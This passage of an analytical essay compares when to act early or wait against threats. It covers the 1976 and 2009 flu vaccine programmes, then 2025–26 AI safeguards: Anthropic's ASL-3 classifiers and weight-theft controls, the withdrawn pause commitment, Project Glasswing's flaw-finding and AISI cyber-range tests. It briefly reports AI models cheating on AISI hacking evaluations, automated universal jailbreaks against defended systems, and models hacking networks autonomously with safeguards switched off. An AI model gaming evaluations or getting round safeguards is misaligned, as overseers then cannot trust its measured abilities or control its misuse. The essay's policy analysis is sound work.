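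The programme's record partly supports this argument. In its busiest week it vaccinated 6.4 million people, and at that rate vaccinating 213 million would have taken 33 weeks. A visible epidemic would have made people hurry, and sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months if swine flu had returned. But the case for waiting depends heavily on that claim, which nobody had tested.

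A rough calculation shows when waiting would have been better. In GAO's *Influenza Pandemic* (2011), the American death toll for the pandemic of 1968 is 34,000. Suppose that vaccinating everyone in advance would prevent half of those deaths, or 17,000, and that waiting for a second outbreak would lose a quarter of this benefit, or 4,250 lives. If no pandemic came, vaccinating 200 million people would cause about 100 deaths from Guillain-Barré syndrome. Write *p* for the probability of a pandemic. Vaccinating at once saves more lives than waiting when

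4,250 × *p* > 100 × (1 − *p*)

which is true if *p* is above about 2.3%. For a pandemic that killed 500,000, the threshold falls to about 0.16%.

Nobody could have done this calculation in March 1976, because the risk of the side effect had not been measured. Still, it suggests that the decision was reasonable at the time, since most of the advisers' private estimates were above 2.3%. By October, more than seven months had passed without a second outbreak, and the probability must have been much lower. The programme's main weakness was that it had no point at which a lower probability would change the plan.

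GAO's 1977 report recommended fixed points for formal review. Sencer objected that officials had reconsidered the programme three times, in June, July and December. Neustadt and Fineberg reply that reviewers need something to check. If the March decision had come with a list of assumptions, such as one dose per person, wide participation by doctors and no need for a liability law, officials would have seen by July that several were false. Ford had only the statement that a pandemic was possible, which remained true all year.

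### The vaccine of 2009

The 2009 pandemic began with another swine flu virus. This one spread widely from the start, so officials had no doubt that it could pass between people.

| 2009 | Epidemic in the United States | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| April | First case found on the 15th | Scientists publish the genetic sequence on the 27th |
| May | First wave peaks | Manufacturers receive the virus; HHS orders doses for trials |
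| June | WHO declares a pandemic on the 11th | Congress approves emergency funds |
| July | First wave declines | HHS forecasts 120–160 million doses for October |
| August | Few cases in most states | Clinical trials begin |
| September | Second wave grows | FDA approves four manufacturers' vaccines |
| October | Second wave peaks | First injections on the 5th; just under 17 million doses shipped by the end of the month |
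| November | Cases fall | More than 61 million doses available by the end of the month |
| December | Few new cases | Anyone who wants the vaccine can get it late in the month |

The vaccine was delayed mainly because the virus grew poorly. Manufacturers used the same egg-based method as for seasonal vaccine, and early batches yielded perhaps a quarter to a half of the usual amount. The factories were also still finishing the seasonal vaccine. HHS (2012), in a review of its own response, concedes that its early forecasts changed often and were wrong. GAO's *COVID-19 Vaccines and the Lessons Learned from H1N1* (2021) reports that HHS had told the public to expect more than 100 million doses by October.

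Local health departments based their plans on those forecasts. The Institute of Medicine's *The 2009 H1N1 Influenza Vaccination Campaign* (2010), a summary of workshops with people who ran the campaign, quotes the head of the CDC's vaccine task force as saying they had been concerned about "a glut of vaccine". Instead, only small amounts arrived at first. Federal advisers had drawn up a short list of 42 million people to vaccinate first if supplies ran low, but they had also told states that most areas would not need it. Much of the early vaccine was a nasal spray unsuitable for pregnant women or people with asthma, who were among those most at risk. Health departments cancelled clinics just as demand peaked. By January doctors had unused vaccine, and people used only 90 million of the 162 million doses made for the public.

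HHS could have avoided part of this with little effort. Its forecasts became more accurate in November, after it placed staff in the factories and required manufacturers to report their schedules in a standard form. It could have done both in May. Better forecasts would have helped states plan for a shortage, though they would not have produced more vaccine.

The government met its official goal of having enough vaccine for the whole population within six months of the declaration of a pandemic. But the goal was unrelated to the speed of the epidemic, so even a programme that ran exactly to plan could have missed the peak. The epidemic peaked about 27 weeks after the first American case, while vaccine became widely available after about 36 weeks, and each injection took another two weeks to take effect.

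### How much the delay mattered

Borse and colleagues at the CDC estimated in 2013 that the American programme had prevented 700,000 to 1.5 million cases of illness and 200 to 500 deaths. These numbers are small compared with the CDC's central estimates for the whole pandemic, which are 61 million cases and about 12,470 deaths. GAO cites upper limits of 89 million cases and 18,300 deaths.

The CDC's published running totals allow a rough estimate of what an earlier supply would have added. Suppose the 81 million people who received the vaccine all became protected on the same day, and the vaccine prevented 60% of their cases and deaths. In a population of 307 million, the programme would then have prevented about 15.8% of the cases and deaths still to come (81 million × 0.6 ÷ 307 million).

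| Day on which everyone vaccinated is protected | Cases still to come | Cases prevented | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October | 39 million | 6.2 million | 1,360 |
| 14 November | 14 million | 2.2 million | 420 |
| 12 December | 6 million | 0.9 million | 210 |

The last two rows are close to Borse and colleagues' range for deaths, which suggests that the method is roughly accurate. The same vaccine eight weeks earlier would have prevented about six times as many cases and deaths. The true gain might have been larger, because vaccinated people also infect fewer others and more people would have wanted the vaccine in October. Before the vaccine arrived, about half of American adults had said they would take it, but only 23% did.

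HHS spent $1.72 billion on producing the vaccine, which by the official estimate works out to between $3.4 million and $8.6 million for each death prevented, excluding the cost of giving the injections. Using the first row of the table instead would lower this to about $1.3 million.

HHS could have stretched the early supply with adjuvants, which it had bought but decided not to use. GSK's European vaccine, which contained an adjuvant, needed 3.75 micrograms of antigen, while the American injections used 15. In principle, the antigen in each early injection could therefore have supplied four, although adjuvants could not have stretched the supply of nasal sprays. In its review, HHS judged that it had made this decision well, and later events in Europe provided a reason for the decision that nobody had known at the time.

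The American government avoided the mistake of 1976 in some respects. It ordered doses for trials before ordering larger quantities, and began vaccinating only after regulators had approved the vaccine. Congress also staged the funding, giving HHS $1.85 billion at once and making up to $5.8 billion more available only if the president declared a need for it. The president never released $1.26 billion of the contingent money, and Congress later took it back.

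### Contracts across Europe

Many European governments had signed advance purchase agreements years earlier because of H5N1. These contracts reserve future vaccine supply and take effect when a pandemic is declared. *Obstacles to pH1N1 Vaccine Availability* (Halabi, 2015) explains that manufacturers promised either a fixed number of doses or priority over other buyers. By the time WHO declared the pandemic, countries including Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands had such agreements or had already placed large orders.

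The declaration was a poor trigger for orders of this size. WHO defined a pandemic by how far the virus had spread, not by how many people it killed, so a mild pandemic activated the same contracts as a severe one. But severity would have been a hard trigger to use because, as HHS points out, doctors see the worst cases first, and nobody can calculate a death rate before knowing how many people have had a mild infection. A better remedy was to let the buyer reduce its order later.

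Britain planned to buy up to 132 million doses, enough for two per person. Trials then showed that one dose was enough for most people, and the disease turned out to be mild. A break clause in the contract with Baxter, the smaller supplier, let the government cancel the rest of that order, but the contract with GSK had no such clause. According to The Independent, Britain received 5 million doses from Baxter and 23.9 million from GSK. The BBC, in *Swine flu vaccine contracts 'lacked get out clauses'*, put the surplus at more than 30 million. That exceeds the 28.9 million doses The Independent says had arrived, so one of the counts may include doses still due.

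Deirdre Hine, a former chief medical officer for Wales, found in the official British review, *The 2009 influenza pandemic* (2010), that the overall spending of £1.2 billion was justified. But she recommended that future vaccine agreements "allow flexibility over the eventual quantities purchased" (Williams, *Public Finance*), because one dose per person had proved sufficient in some pandemics (CIDRAP, *UK pandemic review cites lessons learned for future planning*).

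How much a break clause is worth depends on what the seller charges for it. Suppose it adds 20% to the price per dose and lets the buyer cancel half the order. If the chance of needing the full order is *q*, the average cost, compared with 1 for a fixed order, is

1.2 × (*q* + 0.5 × (1 − *q*)) = 0.6 + 0.6*q*

This is below 1 whenever *q* is less than two-thirds. A government that is unsure whether people will need one dose or two should therefore be willing to pay quite a lot for the clause. Manufacturers have reasons to resist it. Halabi reports that they saw pandemic vaccine as disrupting their other business and wanted certainty in return. A firm that expects cancellations may also build less capacity.

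France had a larger surplus. It ordered 94 million doses for about 65 million people, vaccinated fewer than 6 million, and cancelled 50 million doses in January 2010. The French government had also planned for two doses per person. It relied at first on special vaccination centres instead of family doctors, which probably reduced the number of people vaccinated.

Poland bought no vaccine. Its health minister, Ewa Kopacz, objected that manufacturers wanted the government to accept liability for side effects and that too little was known about the vaccine's safety. Poland recorded about 180 deaths, or just under 5 per million people, compared with 457 in Britain, or about 7 per million. This does not show that refusing was harmless, because countries tested for the virus to different extents and many deaths went unrecorded. But if the British vaccine arrived as late as the American one, it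 could have prevented only a small share of deaths, and Poland gave up little by going without. In a severe pandemic, Poland would have been far worse off, with no contract and every factory already filling other buyers' orders.

Poorer countries were in that position without having chosen it. WHO asked manufacturers to reserve 10% of their production for United Nations agencies to buy, and many replied that their existing contracts prevented it. Advance purchase agreements get vaccine to the countries that hold them sooner, partly by making other countries wait longer. On 10 November 2009, after the American peak, GSK signed an agreement to donate vaccine. Britain signed one on 28 May 2010, about ten weeks before WHO declared the pandemic over.

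### Narcolepsy after Pandemrix

About 30 million people in Europe received Pandemrix, GSK's adjuvanted vaccine. In August 2010 doctors in Sweden and Finland reported an unusual number of children and teenagers with narcolepsy, a lifelong disorder that causes sudden sleep and, in many patients, sudden loss of muscle control. Nohynek and colleagues (2012) studied Finns aged 4 to 19 and found 9 cases per 100,000 among the vaccinated and 0.7 among the unvaccinated, or about one extra case for every 12,000 people vaccinated. In England, Miller and colleagues (2013) estimated one extra case for every 52,000 to 57,500 doses given to children.

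Publicity may explain some of the Finnish excess, since parents and doctors who had heard of the link would look for narcolepsy sooner in vaccinated children, but it is unlikely to explain a thirteenfold difference. The cause is less clear. Researchers first suspected the adjuvant, but studies of other adjuvanted vaccines did not find a comparable increase. In China, narcolepsy became more common after the pandemic among people who had mostly not been vaccinated, so infection itself may trigger it in people at genetic risk.

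A longer trial before the 2009 campaign would probably not have found the narcolepsy risk. At one extra case in 12,000, researchers would need about 36,000 vaccinated children to have a 95% chance of seeing one, and a single case would not show that the vaccine was responsible. Starting with a small group and watching for side effects would not have been much safer. Monitoring in 1976 detected Guillain-Barré syndrome while the campaign was still running because the syndrome appears within weeks, but narcolepsy develops slowly and often takes months or years to diagnose. By August 2010, the European campaigns were over.

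Late supply worsened the balance of risks. A child vaccinated in January 2010 ran the same risk of narcolepsy as one vaccinated in October 2009, but the vaccine could prevent much less illness because most of the epidemic had passed. A government that receives vaccine late therefore has good reason to reconsider whether to give it to people at low risk, even though it has already paid for the doses.

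### How far to trust the inquiries

Neustadt and Fineberg had unusually good access. They read official files, interviewed most of the main participants, and tried to get three to five accounts of every meeting. Four of those participants commented on the first draft. They found that advisers with private estimates of 2% to 20% never compared them, and that a question about stopping went unanswered, which no economic model or clinical trial could have revealed.

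They also knew that no pandemic had come, and they acknowledge this when they call the neglect of Alexander's question sad "by hindsight". Their claim that a smaller programme would have served the country well even if the virus had returned is a guess, because the virus did not return. Califano, who commissioned them, belonged to the administration that had replaced Ford's and removed Sencer from his post. They rejected the popular theory that Ford had acted to win votes. There is no sign that Califano's position influenced their findings, but an inquiry ordered by Sencer might have asked different questions.

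The inquiries of 2009–10 had other limits. The four British health ministers commissioned Hine's review in March 2010 and received it that summer. Lansley (2010), then the English health secretary, told Parliament that the ministers had not asked Hine to comment on operational matters. Hine defended the spending on the grounds that it had probably saved lives, but she said nobody could identify how many, according to The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn*. HHS reviewed its own work, relied on a convenience sample of people involved, and did not audit what they said. GAO was independent, but it interviewed officials in only five states.

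The 2009 pandemic was too mild to show much about how Britain's plans would have coped with a severe one. The UK had 457 deaths, whereas the chief medical officer had warned of up to 65,000 and the planners' worst case was 750,000. A former head of the British government's vaccine team told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that by 2009 the country was probably among the best prepared in the world, if not the best, and this may well have been true of influenza. Hine left it to ministers to decide whether to pay to prepare for the full worst case.

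Some of the inquiries' findings would hold however the outbreaks had turned out. Sencer's memorandum would have set a false deadline for vaccination even if millions had fallen ill. Britain's contract with GSK was inflexible whether or not people needed the vaccine, and HHS's forecasts were wrong whatever the virus did next. These findings are more reliable than the broader verdicts that the 1976 programme was a fiasco and that the 2009 spending was justified, because a different virus could easily have reversed those verdicts. HHS similarly complains that critics of the cost forget how little anyone could predict in the first weeks.

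### Which reforms shortened the lead time

The reform with the clearest effect was the refitting of two American manufacturers' factories before 2009, paid for with money that Congress had approved because of H5N1. According to HHS, the refit doubled the companies' capacity to make the pandemic vaccine. Both companies told GAO that it let them start on that vaccine before they had finished the seasonal one. Without it, the October shortage would have been worse.

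HHS then used its remaining 2009 funds to reduce specific delays in vaccine production. It planned to spend $431 million on new ways of making vaccine, $50 million on a network of factories to fill vials, $30 million on faster tests of strength and sterility, and $24 million on better seed viruses. In 2012 the FDA approved a flu vaccine grown in animal cells instead of eggs, and in 2013 it approved one made by inserting a viral gene into insect cells. Making the second vaccine does not require growing the flu virus, so a strain that grows poorly cannot delay production as it did in 2009. These changes should save weeks, but how many is unknown because there has been no flu pandemic since then. Most American flu vaccine still came from eggs years later.

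Britain did less to improve its vaccine factories, and it still lacked the facilities to make enough vaccine when COVID-19 arrived. Research Professional News' *Swine flu review in 2010 called for a wiser vaccine plan* noted that the government was only then announcing money to build them, ten years after Hine had warned of a more severe pandemic.

Governments applied Neustadt and Fineberg's main lesson to COVID-19. In 2020 the United States and others paid companies to start making vaccines while the trials were still running, and accepted that they would lose the money if a vaccine failed. They began mass vaccination only after regulators had seen results from tens of thousands of volunteers. This saved months, because the first doses were ready when the approvals came, and it let governments wait for evidence before deciding whether to vaccinate.

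## Reports on staged defences against AI-enabled attacks in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, AI developers and governments began to stage their defences against AI-enabled attacks. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, tied the strength of its safeguards to its models' capabilities. It later gave software makers early access to a model unusually good at finding security flaws, instead of releasing it to everyone. Governments were already replacing the encryption that protects internet traffic when AI models found weaknesses in it.

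### Safeguards tied to capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has to strengthen its safeguards. It is a trigger, like a water level on the Thames, but developers check it by testing new models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, linked such thresholds to sets of protections called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). At ASL-2, the baseline, Anthropic trains models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and guards against opportunistic theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. ASL-3 protections should withstand sophisticated attackers other than states.

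Anthropic explains that a model needs the higher level of protection if it has reached the threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that it is far enough below. The rule therefore requires the higher level when the company is unsure.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections without having established that the model needed them. The company had ruled out the need for ASL-3 for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but thought the next ones might well require it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) records that the company therefore began preparing the protections early. Switching them on before confirming that the model had reached the threshold gave the company time to test and refine them before they were needed.

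The protections include classifiers, programs that monitor requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons information. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. To protect the weights, it introduced more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its secure computers. Because the files are so large, copying them under this limit would take a long time, and staff could notice the traffic and block it.

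Acting early used some extra computing and blocked some harmless questions. Anthropic could remove the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold, but nobody can recall stolen weights. Suppose the protections cause a loss of 1 unit a month, and going without them causes an average loss of 50 units a month if the model is dangerous. The protections are then worth having if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 2%. These figures are invented, but when the losses are this unequal, it makes little sense to wait for a firm answer.

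It is less clear how well the protections work. Anthropic's evidence that the classifiers greatly reduce jailbreaking comes from its own tests before launch. *Updates on AISI's work* reports that in February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, introduced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. ASL-3 is meant to limit jailbreaks of this kind. Anthropic had expected new ones to appear and planned to train new classifiers against them, so the protection depends on how quickly it can do that.

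ASL-3's limits on what the model will answer are also threat-specific, because they cover only those four kinds of weapon. A year later the most pressing danger was hacking, which these limits did not address. ASL-3's controls on model weights are more general, because they make it harder to steal a model for any purpose.

Thresholds depend on accurate tests. The institute has found that giving a model more computing power during a test changes its measured ability, so a model that stays below a threshold in one test might cross it in another that allows more computing power. Anthropic's rule of protecting any model not clearly below the threshold is a sensible response to this problem. The institute also found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability, which could make a model look more capable than it is. This could lead a developer to add protections too early, which is less serious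 than adding them too late.

### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, explains that the original policy also committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic (2026) dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February.

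Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor reports that an executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead contains a safety roadmap, risk reports with external review, and recommendations for the whole industry.

The company's argument has some force. If one developer stops while others with similar models carry on, the public may be no safer, and the most careful developer loses influence. But competition was easy to foresee in 2023, and a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would be a heavy burden on the developer. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments. He also reports that some now consider any developer's safety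 promises worthless, which goes too far, because ASL-3 was voluntary too, and Anthropic adopted it before it had to. Anthropic took a fairly easy, reversible step early, and withdrew its commitment to a very burdensome one before taking that step became unavoidable.

Anthropic can also change the policy whenever it likes, and it lists three more versions between 2 April and 26 May 2026. Frequent revision helps to correct mistakes, whereas the Thames plan kept two wrong lead times for a decade. However, a trigger does little to bind a developer that can rewrite it within weeks. GovAI notes that frameworks like this one have been a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A developer cannot revise a law on its own, and the Dutch flood deadlines have the same advantage over the Thames ones.

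### A head start for software makers

In April 2026 Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find serious software flaws much faster than people could. Anthropic judged that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop criminals from misusing such a model. It therefore started Project Glasswing, which gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic planned a general release once it had much stronger safeguards.

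Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report dated 22 May, says that the project's partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them in those two categories. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

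Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain.

| Serious flaws in open-source software by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

Anthropic passed on 175 of the 530 reported flaws without checking them, because some maintainers preferred to receive reports immediately. Maintainers had repaired only 14% of the 530. If all the unchecked findings are real and serious as often as the checked ones, there were nearly 3,900 real and serious flaws in total, and maintainers had repaired about 2% of them.

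Finding flaws had become easy, but people still had to reproduce each one, judge its severity, report it and write a repair. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The low count of repairs partly reflects timing, since maintainers by convention get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, and many reports were only weeks old. Some maintainers also repair flaws without announcing it. Even so, Anthropic acknowledges that it was adding to the work of maintainers who were already overloaded.

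Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average. That figure is probably too low, because it presumably comes from flaws that maintainers had already repaired and leaves out the slow ones. If the first 75 took two weeks each and the other 455 take ten, the true average would be nearly nine weeks.

A patch protects users only once they install it. The software industry usually waits about 45 days after a patch is available before publishing details of the flaw, which gives some idea of how long installation takes. Adding two weeks to write the patch gives a lead time of about two months for ordinary software.

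The two-week average is likely too short for industrial systems, though Anthropic's report gives no separate figures for them. A power station or chemical plant may have to stop production to install a repair, and some old equipment cannot be updated at all.

Organisations that repaired their own code were faster than volunteers. Customers of Anthropic's security tool, which uses a publicly available model, repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Those flaws may have been easier to repair, but the contrast suggests that repairs were limited by a shortage of people to do them. Paying more maintainers would provide standby capacity for whichever flaws turn up. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to get ready for a large number of repairs. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access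 for about 150 more organisations, which would find still more flaws.

The time these measures gained depends on how quickly other models match Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that an OpenAI model reached a similar level in tests by the AI Security Institute, which published the result around the beginning of May, about a month after Glasswing began. Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, were further behind. In July the institute put their lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If that lag applied to Mythos Preview, open models would have matched it between August and November 2026. The institute warns, however, that its figures do not show whether open models will repeat the latest jumps in ability.

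A head start of four to seven months is long enough to fix most ordinary software and install the updates, if maintainers keep up with the reports. It would be too short for a factory that stops for maintenance only once a year.

### The institute's simulated networks

The AI Security Institute measures hacking ability with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into and take over without human help. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which the institute published on 1 December 2026, reports that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest of these, called Zero Energy. It has stronger security controls than the April network,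 and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. With only 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could be as low as about 74%, which would still be enough for an attacker who can try again. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The institute had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", as quoted in Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

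The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards against hacking that users of the public versions would face, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the error cannot explain why the newer models did so much better, but it may have made success easier than it should have been. The results apply most directly to an attacker who has a model without safeguards and a target that nobody is monitoring. They do not show how often attacks would succeed against a company with a competent security team.

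The April and December tests also differed, so their results don't give a rate of improvement, but only eight months separated the first success against a weak network from repeated success against a hardened one. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. A system owner who can install repairs within two months could have waited for the April result and still acted in time, but eight months' warning would be too short for an organisation that needs to replace its encryption, which takes years.

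### Replacing encryption in steps

Secure connections on the internet rely on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key and check each other's identity without prior contact. RSA, one of the most widely used methods, multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the result. It is secure only while nobody can work out the two primes from that result. A large quantum computer could do so quickly. Post-quantum methods run on ordinary computers but rely on mathematical problems that experts think even a quantum computer could not solve.

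On 22 June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum cryptography in two steps, according to The Hacker News (2026). Agencies must use it for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, by the end of 2031. The previous target for the whole government was 2035. The White House's order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), gives quantum computers as the reason for hurrying and does not mention AI in its statement of the threat.

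Keys come first because attackers can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once they can. A forger, by contrast, has to break a signature method while people still trust it.

The length of time a message must stay secret therefore adds to the lead time. Suppose an organisation needs *m* years to change its encryption, and its messages must stay secret for *s* years. A message sent on the last day under the old method must stay secret for another *s* years, so the old method must remain unbroken for *m* + *s* years from the start. An agency that finishes the change at the end of 2030 and holds records that must stay secret for 20 years is relying on the old method until the end of 2050. Fix on failure was good enough for many computers in 2000, but it does not work here because new encryption cannot protect a message that someone has already recorded.

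National security systems follow a separate timetable. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that all new purchases for these systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027. This is a cheap way to stage the work, because owners have to replace equipment eventually and choosing the right kind the first time costs less. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations with valuable data to finish their most urgent work by 1 January 2031.

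### Weaknesses that AI models found in current encryption

RSA keys come in different sizes, measured in bits, and longer keys are much harder to break. The best published method for factoring a large number *N* needs an amount of computing that grows roughly as

e^(1.92 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

By this formula, breaking a 2,048-bit key, a common minimum today, takes about a billion times as much work as breaking a 1,024-bit key. Owners have therefore been able to stay ahead of faster computers by using longer keys.

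In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Such a weakness could make the formula above irrelevant, so a longer key might not help. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the official American post-quantum standards.

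They have not said which methods are weak or how much easier an attack has become. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had been briefed on the discovery, told people to assume that it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of current methods. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects this and other early reactions.

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the owners of national security systems to speed up their conversion immediately. American agencies said jointly that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". British officials also saw no immediate threat, and the NCSC referred organisations to its existing timelines.

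| Who has to act | What they have to do | Deadline | Changed after the December disclosures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | Buy only quantum-resistant products | 1 January 2027 | No |
| US federal agencies | Convert key agreement in their most important systems | End of 2030 | No |
| US federal agencies | Convert digital signatures in the same systems | End of 2031 | No |
| UK organisations with valuable data | Finish the most urgent work | 1 January 2031 | No |
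| Anthropic and OpenAI | Convert their own systems | First half of 2027 | Yes, from several years later |

KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* confirms that the British date did not change. The large American change, from 2035 to 2030 and 2031, came in June, before the disclosures. Only the two companies had brought their dates forward between then and 5 December, though a government could hardly have rewritten a national timetable in the three days after the disclosures.

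The two companies that know most about the weaknesses now plan to finish at least three and a half years before the main government deadlines. Google had already set itself a date of 2029. Changing their own systems costs these companies money, so it is better evidence of concern than a press statement. But their job is easier than most, because they have modern software, plenty of engineers and little of the old equipment that a water company or hospital depends on. If the official dates are right for organisations that need years to convert, setting earlier ones might lead to missed deadlines or hurried work instead of earlier protection.

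Moving early also risks choosing the wrong replacement. In the same week, Anthropic published a method, unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses, that weakens the mathematics behind two of the main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Otto reports that the method does not break either standard in practice but left the company "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. The National Cyber Security Centre concluded that the research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography and advised organisations to continue as planned (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

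Buyers of H5N1 vaccine faced the same difficulty when they had to guess the strain. Organisations that use encryption have a better option, because they can design their systems so that one method is easy to swap for another. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* recommends this because cryptography is developing faster than people are used to. The NSA advises starting with similar groundwork, such as listing where an organisation uses public-key methods and deciding what to do about equipment that nobody can update. This work is general preparedness, useful whichever method fails next, and there is no reason to defer it.

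### What outsiders can check

The oldest of these decisions was 19 months old in December 2026, and most were less than a year old. It is too early to know whether the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 prevented an attack, or whether attackers would have used the flaws that Glasswing found. Like the absence of a flood in London, the absence of a catastrophe since then is weak evidence, because one was unlikely in so short a period anyway.

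Much of the information also comes from companies that gain if people think their models are powerful and their precautions sound. Six independent security firms did most of the checking of the open-source software flaws and found that about nine in ten were real, so the basic finding about Mythos Preview is fairly secure. The benefit to the public is less certain. A useful test would compare later attacks on scanned and unscanned software, but it would need care because Anthropic chose the most important programs, which attackers probably prefer too.

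Secrecy makes the encryption case the hardest to judge. American and British officials have confirmed that the discovery is real, but outside cryptographers cannot assess how serious it is while the companies withhold the details. The companies have good reason to, since publishing the method would help attackers while most systems still use the old encryption. But without the details, a hospital or water company cannot work out for itself whether 2031 is soon enough.

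The AI Security Institute has less reason to exaggerate than a developer, and its tests include a comparison with an older model. But its December results cover only OpenAI's models, and it expects to test other companies' models later. It should be easier to tell whether the encryption work is on schedule. By the middle of 2027, the American purchasing rule will have been in force for six months, and Anthropic and OpenAI's deadline for converting their own systems will have passed.

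## Which conditions for safe waiting AI threats meet

Leaving office computers unrepaired until 2000 did little harm, while waiting for a matched flu vaccine in 2009 meant that most doses came after the peak. Six conditions account for most of the differences between such cases:

- **Waiting brings useful information.** By October 1976, seven months without a second outbreak had made a pandemic much less likely. But owners of embedded chips would have learned nothing from waiting if nobody had tested any.
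- **The lead time is shorter than the warning time.** Evacuating embassy families takes weeks, and in 1999 officials had months to decide. New Orleans had a few days' warning of Katrina and needed years to build levees.
- **Losses in the meantime are limited or reversible.** A video shop can cancel a wrong bill, but the Sheffield laboratory could not give pregnant women back the weeks in which a correct result would have helped them.
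- **Late starters can copy early ones.** Italy could use repair tools that others had already paid for. Countries without vaccine contracts in 2009 had to wait behind those that had them.
- **The threat does not adapt to the defence.** A higher sea wall in one town does not make the tide rise in the next.
- **The means of acting later stay in working order.** The United States refitted two vaccine factories before 2009, but did not replace the masks it used that year.

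| What people put off | Useful information | Lead time shorter than warning | Limited losses | Can copy others | Threat does not adapt | Means kept ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a new Thames barrier | Yes | Doubtful since 2026 | So far | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Finishing the New Orleans levees | Little | No | No | Little | Yes | No |
| Y2K repairs to office systems, until they failed | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
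| Y2K repairs to critical systems, until they failed | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| H5N1 vaccine, until the pandemic strain appears | Yes | No | So far | Partly | No | Partly |
| Swine flu injections in 1976, until a second outbreak | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Mostly | Yes |
| Flu vaccine in 2009, until it matched the strain | Yes | No | No | No | Mostly | Partly |
| Replacing American masks after 2009 | No | No | Until 2020 | No | Yes | No |

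The conditions matter in different ways, so counting the yeses in a row is misleading. Waiting is worthwhile only if it will bring information or if protection is about to get cheaper. Long lead times and low losses can make up for each other. Office systems gave no warning, but their failures did little damage, and a severe threat can wait if protection will still arrive first. When both conditions fail, as in 2009, waiting is dangerous even if the others hold. Copying, adaptation and readiness mainly affect how much a late response costs and how likely it is to work.

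### How far capabilities move during a delay

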